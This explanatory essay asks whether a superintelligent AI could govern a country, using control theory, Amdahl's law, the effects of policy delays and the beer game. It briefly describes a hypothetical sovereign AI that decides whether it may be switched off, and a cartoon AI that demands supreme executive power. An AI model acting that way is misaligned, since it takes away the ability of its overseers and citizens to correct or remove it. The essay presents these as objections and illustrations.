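# Could a superintelligent AI govern a nation? What speed of thought can and cannot do against delay, feedback and complexity

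## What it would mean for a machine to govern, and what it would have to steer

Government by artificial intelligence is the idea that a machine could make some or all of the decisions that now fall to ministers, legislatures and central banks. The idea was long confined mainly to fiction, but it has become a common subject of argument as AI systems have grown more capable. In November 2026, leading figures at several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand that power to a superintelligent system. Much of the appeal lies in the prospect of a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a cabinet, but it is not obvious how much that speed would help in running a country. Economies, ecosystems and the climate respond late, out of proportion to what a government does, and often somewhere other than where it acts. Government by machine should be judged against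 existing governments and markets, which often perform badly.

### Four jobs a machine could hold

People who argue about AI government often have different jobs in mind. The most modest is the adviser, which might tell a finance minister which of several budgets would leave the fewest people out of work. The minister is free to ignore the answer. An operator controls a single policy instrument, such as the interest rate or the year's cod quota, within limits that people set. A central planner allocates production and resources by command. It decides, for example, how much steel goes into bridges and how much into cars, instead of leaving this to trade between owners. A sovereign has the last word on everything, including whether anyone may switch it off. A governor is any AI system that holds decision-making power over a country or some part of its affairs, so an adviser is not, strictly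 speaking, a governor.

An argument against one of these proposals may not apply to another. Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* applies this argument to AI. It is an objection to the planner, and is much weaker against an operator that sets one interest rate and leaves prices and ownership alone. The fear that nobody could remove a bad ruler is an objection to the sovereign but hardly applies to the adviser.

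The roles can also overlap. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range goals. The notes describe the line between the two as thin. An operator told to "keep inflation at 2 percent" and then left unsupervised for ten years would be close to that line.

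Even an adviser can end up in charge. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan to clear the national debt within a year and warns officials to follow it exactly. They do not, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for rescuing it. The cartoon is not evidence about real machines, but it illustrates how officials can be left with very little to decide when they cannot check the advice they are given and it works only if they follow all of it.

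### Superintelligence and the speed advantage

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the three forms described in his later book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that a chimpanzee cannot, however long it tries.

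A mind with a speed advantage can do the same thinking as people in far less time. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To such a fast mind, the outside world seems to slow down, and a dropped teacup takes hours to reach the carpet. Everything a government waits for would seem slower too. At ten thousand times human speed, the three months between quarterly figures for national output would feel like 2,500 years.

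Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a mind that was at first only faster could become wiser too. If it did a thousand years of work each day, it could spend some of that time designing a better mind. This seems right for whatever thinking can supply, but thinking can't supply measurements that nobody took, such as last year's rainfall in a valley with no rain gauge.

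### What a governor would have to steer

A country is a complex adaptive system, or several stacked together. Such a system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to attempts to steer them. *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples the cells of a body, the ants of a colony and the people in the global economy. Road traffic is a more everyday example. A city widens a busy road and the journey gets quicker. People who used to take the train or stay at home notice and start driving, and before long the road is full again.

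A few terms describe how such systems move. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The water in a bathtub is a stock; the tap and the drain are flows. The arithmetic is only this:

stock at the end = stock at the start + inflow − outflow

Yet people misunderstand what follows from it. If the drain takes 5 litres a minute and the tap is turned down from 10 litres to 6, the water still rises, but more slowly. Similarly, a government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt.

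A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its start. In a reinforcing loop, the first change grows, as savings do when interest earns interest. At 5 percent a year, the balance doubles in about fourteen years. A balancing loop works against the first change, as when a thermostat turns off the boiler once the room is warm.

Nonlinearity means effects are out of proportion to their causes. Two painkillers ease a headache, but taking twenty may destroy the liver. In a nonlinear system, which feedback loop dominates can also change over time. An epidemic speeds up while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then slows as it runs out of people to infect, even if nobody changes their behavior.

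Effects can also turn up late or elsewhere. In a shower with a long pipe, you turn the tap, the water stays cold, you turn it further, and half a minute later you scald yourself. A flood wall can keep one town dry but send the water on to the next town downstream.

### Forrester's case against intuition

Each of these things is easy to understand on its own, but Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics (the computer simulation of stocks, flows and feedback loops), thought that almost nobody could understand them in combination. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), which grew out of testimony to a congressional subcommittee, he argued that societies are "multi-loop nonlinear feedback systems" and that the human mind never evolved the ability to interpret them.

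Forrester held that people mostly describe the parts of a system correctly but go wrong in working out what the parts will do together. They know what they are doing at work, what information they act on and what pressures they face. System dynamics modellers can show the error by building a model from one person's assumptions, refining it until that person agrees with every one, and then running it. Forrester reported that the model usually does not behave as the person expected. In troubled companies, his group often found that the policies managers had adopted as remedies were enough, by themselves, to produce the trouble.

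Forrester's main example is low-cost housing. A city with poor districts builds more of it. The new homes attract poor families from elsewhere and take up land where an employer might have built. People keep arriving until there are far too few jobs and living standards have fallen enough to stop the inflow. The district is now poorer than before, so the pressure for cheap housing rises, and the city builds again. Forrester concluded that such districts had too few jobs and too much cheap housing, and that a city wanting to help its poor residents should have less of it. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people move in until they have cancelled out any improvement.

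Forrester's wider lesson depends less on that case. In his experience, the apparent cause of a problem is often another symptom that occurs alongside it. A small push at certain points changes the whole system, but people rarely look there, and those who find such a point tend to push it the wrong way. Timing also misleads people, because a policy that helps for five or ten years usually does harm afterwards.

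The same paper also shows how modelling can fail. Forrester's model of the world linked population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital that goes to farming. In its basic run, the quality of life had fallen far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. In reality, the world's population passed eight billion in 2022 and kept rising. Each run took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, even in 1971. A computer a million times faster would have produced the same wrong curve sooner. Forrester had already conceded that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.

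### From speed to good government

Still, Forrester's diagnosis is useful to anyone who wants a machine to govern. If people fail because they cannot trace the consequences of what they already know, and computers can, then the remedy looks obvious. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Governing is a thinking problem. What mainly limits how well a country is run is how much its rulers can think through in the time they have.
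2. A superintelligent AI would think vastly faster than any person.
3. So it would govern vastly better.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book of the same name, comes close to a strong form of the first premise. It suggests that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) applies this idea to the state, arguing that government has outgrown human "cognitive bandwidth" and needs artificial general intelligence to cope. The US tariff schedule runs to 4,334 pages, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed a thousand. No legislator can hold that much text in mind, so the diagnosis is persuasive on this point.

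Another of Atreides's examples works less well. Since 1922 the states of the American Southwest have allotted themselves 15 million acre-feet a year from the Colorado River, which is more than the river carries on average. Seeing the shortfall takes little bandwidth, and it has been public knowledge for decades. The difficulty is that fixing it would require some of the states to give up water they regard as theirs.

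Most objections are to the first premise. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. He argues, for example, that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing research, because the answer needs new experiments, and experiments on living things take months or years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more measured argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He notes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful. This makes the first premise a matter of degree, with a different answer for each part of governing. Intelligence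 helps a great deal with checking a tariff schedule for contradictions, which is nearly all thinking, but much less with finding out whether a new school curriculum works, which is nearly all waiting.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects AI to struggle with predictions about complex systems for the same reason that central planners did, which is a lack of data. Forrester held nearly the reverse, that governments have enough information but cannot see what follows from it. It matters a good deal which of them is right, and the answer may differ between a city's housing and a national economy. *The political economy of complexity* (2022) goes further than Sunstein and argues that the obstacle to planning without private property lies in the nature of complex adaptive systems, so better technology would not remove it.

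The second premise is also weaker than it looks because no single thinker runs a country. Hardly anyone denies that a machine could think faster than one person. But countries are run by organisations, and the economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), calls corporations and democracies superintelligences that already exist. Bostrom sets the bar higher and would not count them, but on either view the machine's rival is an organisation of many thousands of people with computers of their own. It is less clear whether this helps the rival. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments are slow compared with their own members. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the assistant there. A fast machine might have its greatest advantage in this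 kind of slow institutional thinking.

A last group of critics accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. "Better" has to mean better for someone, and speed can help achieve bad aims as well as good ones. Carvalho, for example, reads the yogurt in the story as the economic and political elite that will emerge from the AI revolution with new forms of power, and argues that we should ask who controls the people who control the machine.

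## What faster thinking speeds up, and what it does not

How much a fast mind would help a government depends on how much of the government's time goes into thinking. One round of governing has four steps. Officials observe that something has changed, decide what to do, carry out the decision and wait for it to take effect. Suppose an economy slips into recession. The statistics office needs 3 months to collect the figures that show it. The finance ministry and parliament take 6 months to agree on a tax cut, and the tax office takes another 3 to change what employers withhold from wages. Households and firms then take 18 months to respond in full:

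3 + 6 + 3 + 18 = 30 months

Deciding instantly would cut the round to 24 months, a saving of one fifth. A governor that thought just ten times faster than people would get nearly all of that saving, because it would decide in 18 days and the round would last 24.6 months. Thinking a million times faster would save only about 18 days more.

Suppose a short power line takes 60 months from application to first carrying power, and 48 of those months are spent reviewing the permit. If the review were instant, the line would be ready in 12 months, a fifth of the time.

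Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time, and it becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large *s* gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). This limit is 1.25 for the recession, where *p* is 0.2, and 5 for the power line, where *p* is 0.8.

Even these limits are generous, because making a decision takes more than thinking. Parliament's six months include bargaining between parties and waiting for votes. A permit review may include a bird survey that has to cover a nesting season, and a period in which neighbors can object. An AI governor could save time by abolishing the objection period, but neighbors would lose their right to object.

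However, a good thinker may need fewer rounds. If people need five rounds of 30 months to find a tax policy that works, and the AI governor needs two rounds of 24 months, the search takes 4 years instead of 12½. The AI could also plan in advance for thousands of possible crises.

### What Sandberg found about time compression

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) examines time compression, in which computers do the same work in less and less time. Sandberg found that computing can speed up much more than the things around it. Chips switch about a hundred thousand times more slowly than the physics of ordinary matter allows, but signals in optical fiber already travel at 70 percent of the speed of light. Sensors and machinery also limit what a fast computer can do. The more often a sensor takes a sample, the less light or sound reaches it each time, until noise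 obscures the signal. Large machines take a long time to move, however fast the computer controlling them. Sandberg concluded that fast computation helps small systems in intense surroundings more than large systems with weak, uncertain signals; a country is an extreme case of the second kind.

Still, speed has real value. An office that settles a claim in a second instead of an hour can settle far more claims. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which a slower system could not do. Computing a weather forecast in a few hours rather than years makes it useful. Speed can also make a system stable, since a controller that reacts late tends to overcorrect. Many of these gains come once a machine is fast enough for the task, and more speed adds little after that. Airbag electronics were fast enough by the early 1970s, and later speedups mostly made the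 decision to fire more sophisticated.

Sandberg mainly warns that fast systems can escape the people who are supposed to control them. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier, and the price of oil jumped. Traders had no time to double-check, and once the price was moving, acting only on the truth was no longer profitable. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, but these respond only to the kinds of trouble someone described beforehand. Similarly, a legislature overseeing a governor that issued a thousand regulations a day could write rules about which regulations to stop, but it would miss whatever the rules left out.

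He also expected speed to change what governments do. Routine, well-defined decisions are the easiest to automate, so a state may come to favor them over slow, messy ones that call for judgment. It also makes little sense to decide before the necessary information arrives. Our governor could cut taxes after one month of figures instead of three, but it would sometimes be responding to a recession that was not happening. If the early choice is irreversible, it also rules out a better-informed one later.

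### Marginal returns to intelligence

Sandberg wrote about speed, but most people expect a superintelligence to be wiser as well as faster. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) covers both. He imagines AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. How much extra intelligence helps with a task, which he calls its marginal returns, depends on what else is in short supply, as with the air force that had run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit those returns. The right-hand column below applies them to government.

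| What holds intelligence back | Amodei's example | An example from governing |
|---|---|---|
| A slow outside world | Experiments on animals take months | A new rail line takes years to change where people live and work |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories | A country has few banking crises to learn from |
| Intrinsic complexity | Huge computing power predicts a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Next year's harvest depends on next year's weather |
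| Human constraints | Regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power | Voters reject a carbon tax |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No power station turns all its heat into electricity |

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, and treats only physical law as absolute. Intelligent machines could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A reader in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks he concedes too much, and asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, which is a reason to examine each bottleneck separately, and some look much harder to get around than others. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes an interview in which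 Amodei doubts that even a "Machine God" would be much more effective than a very large number of geniuses.

He is less sure about economic policy than about science, because economies are complex and subject to many human constraints. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and does not think governments should hand economic policy over to one even if it could. But he sees room for "AI finance ministers and central bankers" in poor countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and he credits planners who focused on a few important policies, such as promoting exports, without trying to run everything. He thinks AI might match or beat that record. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this would bring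 sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years.

The arithmetic works only at the slow end of that range. An income of $2,000 growing at 20 percent a year reaches about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level, and population growth would lower both figures. The East Asian record shows that policy can matter enormously. It is weaker evidence that governments in poor countries lack intelligence, since the main lessons have been public for decades and many governments have not followed them. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, noting that corruption causes poverty, which causes more corruption.

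Since then he has changed his mind about the pace of AI more than about what limits its effects. In 2024 he thought that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine because the other limits would then hold back progress. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that developers must slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. His hopes for medicine have hardly changed, and he still believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He now worries, much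 as Sandberg did, that AI will advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it.

### Why a country learns slowly

Of Amodei's five limits, the need for data may be the most awkward for a government. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945. Suppose a governor wants to know whether tax cuts or public works end a recession sooner. Even if past governments had obligingly used each remedy half the time, it would have six cases of each, with causes as different as an oil shock, a banking collapse and a pandemic. The uncertainty in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent cases:

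standard error = s / √n

Here *s* measures how much the cases differ from one another, and *n* is the number of cases. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many cases, or 48 recessions instead of 12. At the postwar rate, the other 36 would take about 240 years, and a mind that runs a million times faster would have to wait just as long.

More detailed records help less than one might hope. A billion card payments from 2009 can show a lot about which households stopped spending, but they all come from the same recession. Other countries' recessions add some cases, but many of these aren't independent, because the 2008 crisis hit dozens of countries at once and for related reasons.

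Feedback is scarcest for rare, large events. But a benefits office handles thousands of claims a week, and a city's traffic lights cycle hundreds of times a day. A governor could learn quickly from either, so thinking faster would help much more there.

### A century of progress in a decade

The most ambitious answer to these limits is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, so the total will rise sharply once AI's effort matches the human effort.

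"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" does not assume that ten times the research effort brings ten times the progress, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working side by side get in each other's way. Allowing for both, it estimates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times the research effort by the end of the decade. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well raises the estimate to about 10,000 times. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with human researchers.

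With a margin that large, the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong, provided that more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a reasonable argument that it often can. Technological progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could still advance quickly if particle physics and medicine stalled. But the steps in a round of governing come one after another, and even a brilliant tax decision does not shorten the 18 months that households and firms take to respond to it.

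### Ways to shorten the wait

A governor could still improve the other steps, however, starting with better use of old data. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to go back over existing results in far more detail than people have time for. Amodei gives an example of what such a search might find. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Government archives may hold similar overlooked findings. American states have changed their minimum wages, school rules and taxes at different times, and an AI could compare thousands of neighboring counties that nobody has yet compared. It might also learn much more from the twelve recessions on record, though it could not add to their number.

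Simulation can replace some experiments. A new drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the approval process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Amodei thinks AI models may soon be able to predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and what dose to test, which would make some trials unnecessary. He also suggests using surrogate endpoints, early signs that reliably predict a later result. For a school reform, reading scores at seven might be used to predict earnings at thirty. The governor would then learn sooner whether the reform was working, although its effect on earnings would take just as long to appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could often replace experiments even in the social sciences. This is harder to believe, because a drug model can draw on thousands of earlier drugs, while a model of a national economy has only those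 dozen recessions, and in chaotic systems small errors soon make any forecast useless.

Running many experiments at once also saves time. Two hundred school districts could try twenty curriculums in the same year, and the governor would learn in one year what might otherwise take twenty. Amodei relies heavily on this in biology, where he thinks most of the big discoveries do not depend on one another. Delays still add up when one experiment has to build on the last, which is why he expects a century of progress in biology in perhaps ten years but is very skeptical that it could happen in one. Some government policies also can't be split up for testing. A country with one currency has one central bank interest rate, so it cannot try 3 percent in the north and 5 percent in the south.

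Robots and sensors would shorten the physical steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI first to direct people in running more experiments and later to use robots for them. Amodei likewise expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them. In government, satellites could count crops and robots could build roads around the clock. In the recession example, if card payments revealed the downturn in a week and the tax office needed only one month to act, a round with instant decisions would take a little over 19 months instead of 30. A little under half of that saving comes from faster observation and execution, and the rest from faster decisions. Nearly all the remaining time is how long people take to respond. A clever governor might shorten that too by choosing tools that work sooner, such as sending people cash.

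People disagree about how much humans would slow this down. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that slow adoption is an excuse people make for AI that can't yet do the job. Patel argued that an AI system should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. Amodei replied that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He said that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that 50 years after the polio vaccine, health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the remotest parts of Africa. Patel has a point about office work, which is already done on computers. But much of what governments do is more like vaccination, because somebody has to reach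 each person and that person has to agree.

If technology does speed up as much as Forethought expects, governing will also get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. A fast governor would at least have time to think in such a crisis. It would have more trouble with policies that take effect slowly. Even if it chose a tax cut the moment a recession began, the cut would take two years to have its full effect. At ten times the historical pace, those two years would bring twenty years' worth of new technology, and the economy might by then need a different policy.

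## Acting on late news: how delays limit any controller

A tax cut that takes full effect after a recession has ended can feed a boom, and measures to curb the boom may then deepen the next recession. Anyone who uses old information to correct a stock risks overcorrecting in the same way.

Suppose a flood destroys 100,000 tonnes of a country's grain reserve. Warehouse reports take two months to reach the ministry. Each month the ministry buys a fixed share of the shortfall in the latest report, and the grain arrives a month later. If the report shows a surplus, the ministry sells the same share. It doesn't adjust for what it has bought or sold since the report. The table gives the shortfall in thousands of tonnes; negative numbers are surpluses.

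| Month | Ministry corrects a tenth | Ministry corrects half | Ministry corrects all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | −100 |
| 6 | 61 | −75 | −200 |
| 8 | 46 | −50 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 25 | 400 |

By month 4, the ministry that corrects half has refilled the reserve exactly. But its latest report describes month 2, when the whole 100,000 tonnes was still missing, so it buys 50,000 more, and another 25,000 the month after. It then sells too much, though its swings get smaller. The ministry that tries to correct everything at once ends up with a shortfall four times as large as the one the flood caused. The timid ministry never overshoots, but a third of the original shortfall remains after ten months. Reading the reports a million times faster would not change the numbers in the table, because the reports would still be two months old.

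### Why a stronger reaction can make things worse

Mathematicians write the same situation as an equation:

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

Here *x* is the distance from the target, τ (tau) is the delay, and *k* is the share of the gap that the controller tries to close per month. The outcome depends only on the product kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, lists the possibilities:

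- Up to 1/e, about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly.
- Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the stock overshoots, but the swings die away.
- At exactly π/2 the swings never end.
- Above π/2 they grow.

At the π/2 limit, one full swing lasts four times the delay. The response to the stock's largest deviation therefore arrives a quarter of a swing late, just as the stock reaches its target, and pushes it past.

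If a policy takes 18 months to work, a government that corrects 2 percent of the gap to its target each month will reach the target smoothly. If it corrects more than 8.7 percent a month, it will cause growing swings. Faster decisions raise this limit a little. In the recession example, instant decisions cut the total delay from 30 months to 24, which would raise the limit from 5.2 to 6.5 percent a month.

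Real delays are rarely a single number, since some households spend a tax cut in a week and others in a year. In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved that a system that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable when the delay is spread out around the same average. The π/2 rule is therefore conservative when delays are spread out.

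### Predicting past the delay

The grain ministry's mistake was to forget its own purchases. Engineers avoid this mistake with predictor control. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) extends the method to systems whose behavior changes over time, such as heat spreading through a material. The controller first estimates the present state from whatever its sensors measure. It then uses a model to predict the state at the moment when today's action will take effect, including the effects of actions already on the way. Finally, it chooses the action that suits that predicted state.

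With a predictor, the grain ministry buys 100,000 tonnes as soon as the first bad report arrives. The next report also shows 100,000 tonnes missing, but the ministry subtracts what it has just bought and orders nothing. The reserve is full by month 3 and stays full. With an accurate model, a controller can react strongly to old news without overshooting, and a superintelligent governor ought to be good at building accurate models.

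No model can include a shock that has not happened yet and that nothing foretells. Suppose random shocks hit the economy every month, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their effects accumulate. If an action takes 18 months to work, then 18 new shocks arrive before it does. The variances of independent shocks add up:

variance = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 18

smallest possible error = √18 ≈ 4.2

No controller, however clever, can keep its typical error below 4.2 times the size of a monthly shock. With no control, the error reaches 11 times a monthly shock after ten years and keeps growing. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) calculates how well a controller can do if it always corrects a fixed share of the last gap it observed. With the best choice of share, the variance is about 1.53 times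 the delay, which here means a typical error of 5.3 times a monthly shock. Perfect modeling therefore makes the error about a fifth smaller than the best fixed-share rule does.

That comparison makes the rule of thumb look better than it should, because the controller's own past actions are the only thing to model in this example. A better mind might also find warning signs of shocks that look random to people, which would lower the floor on the error. Otherwise only a shorter delay lowers it, and halving the floor requires cutting the delay to a quarter. Shortening the delay from 30 months to 24 lowers the floor from 5.5 to 4.9.

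### Problems that grow during the delay

In an outbreak, the problem feeds on itself. If cases double every 3 days and officials see them 10 days late, the outbreak has grown by a factor of

2^(10/3) ≈ 10

by the time they see it. Kunisch and Rodrigues show why delay is so dangerous here. To stop something that grows by itself, the correction has to be stronger than the growth, but the delay limits how strong a correction can be before it causes swings of its own. As the delay gets longer, the gap between "too weak" and "too strong" narrows. It closes completely when the delay reaches 1 divided by the growth rate. For this outbreak that is about 4.3 days, so at 10 days no fixed proportional response to old case counts would work.

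The result applies to responses that subtract an amount proportional to the last known case count, such as isolating patients. Closing schools slows the growth itself, so it can still work after a longer delay, although by then there are ten times as many cases. Forecasting can also help, but errors in the current count grow in the forecast. If officials miss 100 current cases, their forecast for ten days ahead will be about 1,000 too low.

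A governor that decided one day faster would face about 20 percent fewer cases when it acted. Tests that revealed infections five days sooner would cut that case count by more than two thirds.

### Delays in economic policy

The economist A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, brought this kind of analysis to economic policy in two papers of 1954 and 1957. He compared three ways for a government to respond to a fall in output. It could act on the size of the current shortfall, the total shortfall built up over time, or how fast the shortfall was changing. The first never quite closed the gap. The second closed it but tended to set off cycles, which the third helped to damp. In the later paper, Phillips ran simulations on electronic machines and found that a policy that steadied an economy under one pattern of delays could destabilize it under another.

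Milton Friedman reached a more general result without modeling the economy at all, in an essay of 1951 that he reprinted in 1953. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, σ_p the standard deviation of the policy's own effect on income, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

variance with the policy = σ_d² + σ_p² + 2ρσ_dσ_p

The policy makes income steadier only if this is less than σ_d², that is, if

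ρ < −σ_p / 2σ_d

For a policy to help, the correlation between its effects and the disturbance must be below −0.25 if the effects are half as large as the disturbance, and below −0.5 if they are equally large. A policy whose timing is no better than chance always makes things worse.

Delay can easily ruin the correlation between the government's push and the economy's swings. Suppose the economy rises and falls in a regular six-year cycle, and the government pushes against the latest swing it has seen. If the push arrives 6 months late, the correlation is −0.87, which is very good. At 12 months it is −0.5, and at 18 months it is zero. At 30 months it is +0.87, so the government is adding to both the booms and the slumps. A governor that decided instantly, but still acted 24 months late because of other delays, would have a correlation of +0.5 and would do better to leave the economy alone.

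The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organization, cites Friedman's essay in describing his preference for fixed long-run rules over short-run discretion. The formula itself is neutral between the two. A governor that could forecast the economy two years ahead would easily meet its condition and could do a lot of good. Such forecasts would be simple if the economic cycle were perfectly regular, but real recessions come at irregular intervals.

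William Brainard added another reason for restraint in 1967. Governments are unsure how strongly their policies work, and a bigger dose brings a bigger range of possible results. In his simplest case, the best policy aims to close only part of the gap:

share of the gap to close = 1 / (1 + v²)

Here *v* is the uncertainty about the policy's effect divided by the effect the government expects. If a billion dollars of spending should raise output by a billion, give or take half a billion, *v* is 0.5 and the government should aim to close 80 percent of the gap. If the uncertainty is as large as the expected effect, the government should aim to close half. A governor with better estimates could safely do more, although data from a dozen recessions may not be enough to produce them. Brainard's advice has exceptions, some of which he pointed out himself. It would be wrong for an outbreak, where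 a response that is too weak fails altogether.

### The beer game

The beer game provides the best evidence of how much of the trouble comes from the delay and how much from bad decisions about it. MIT developed this board game to teach management students about Forrester's kind of system. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they have received and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. Beer arrives at least four weeks after it is ordered, or three weeks at the factory. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 onward.

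In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989), Sterman analyzed eleven games with reliable records, played by students and executives. The average team ran up costs of $2,028, while a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204. When demand rose once, from four cases to eight, factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Stocks fell, overshot and fell again in swings of about 21 weeks.

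The rule used only information the players had, so almost nine tenths of their costs came from poor decisions, even though the delays made those decisions hard. Sterman estimated how each player decided what to order, and found that on average they took account of only 34 percent of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter walks past. One factory player tried to make up about two thirds of any shortage each week and ignored the beer already on order. That player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later climbed to 69 cases. Another factory player counted all the beer on order and tried to make up 35 percent of any shortage each week, and this player's orders varied less than the orders coming in.

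The pipeline is easy to overlook because beer on order costs nothing until it arrives, while an empty shelf costs money every week. Players also learned little from their mistakes. Afterward, most blamed the customers, and when Sterman asked them to draw customer demand, they drew large waves. Many said better forecasts would have helped, but the swings still appeared when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player in advance how likely each level of demand was.

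Sterman doubted that real managers forget their own orders. He thought the problem was more likely to arise across a whole market, where nobody knows what everyone else has ordered. When office rents are high, for example, many developers may start building at once, each unaware of the others' plans. A governor that could see every building permit could add up the office space on the way and publish the total, without having to decide who builds what.

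### How AI systems play it

Recent language models don't always count the beer on order, although they should find it easy. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a copy of the same model in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. GPT-4o mini, an older model, did roughly twice as badly as the students. GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower than the students'. Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, had costs 77 percent lower, and about 80 percent lower when it was given a spending limit and information about customer demand.

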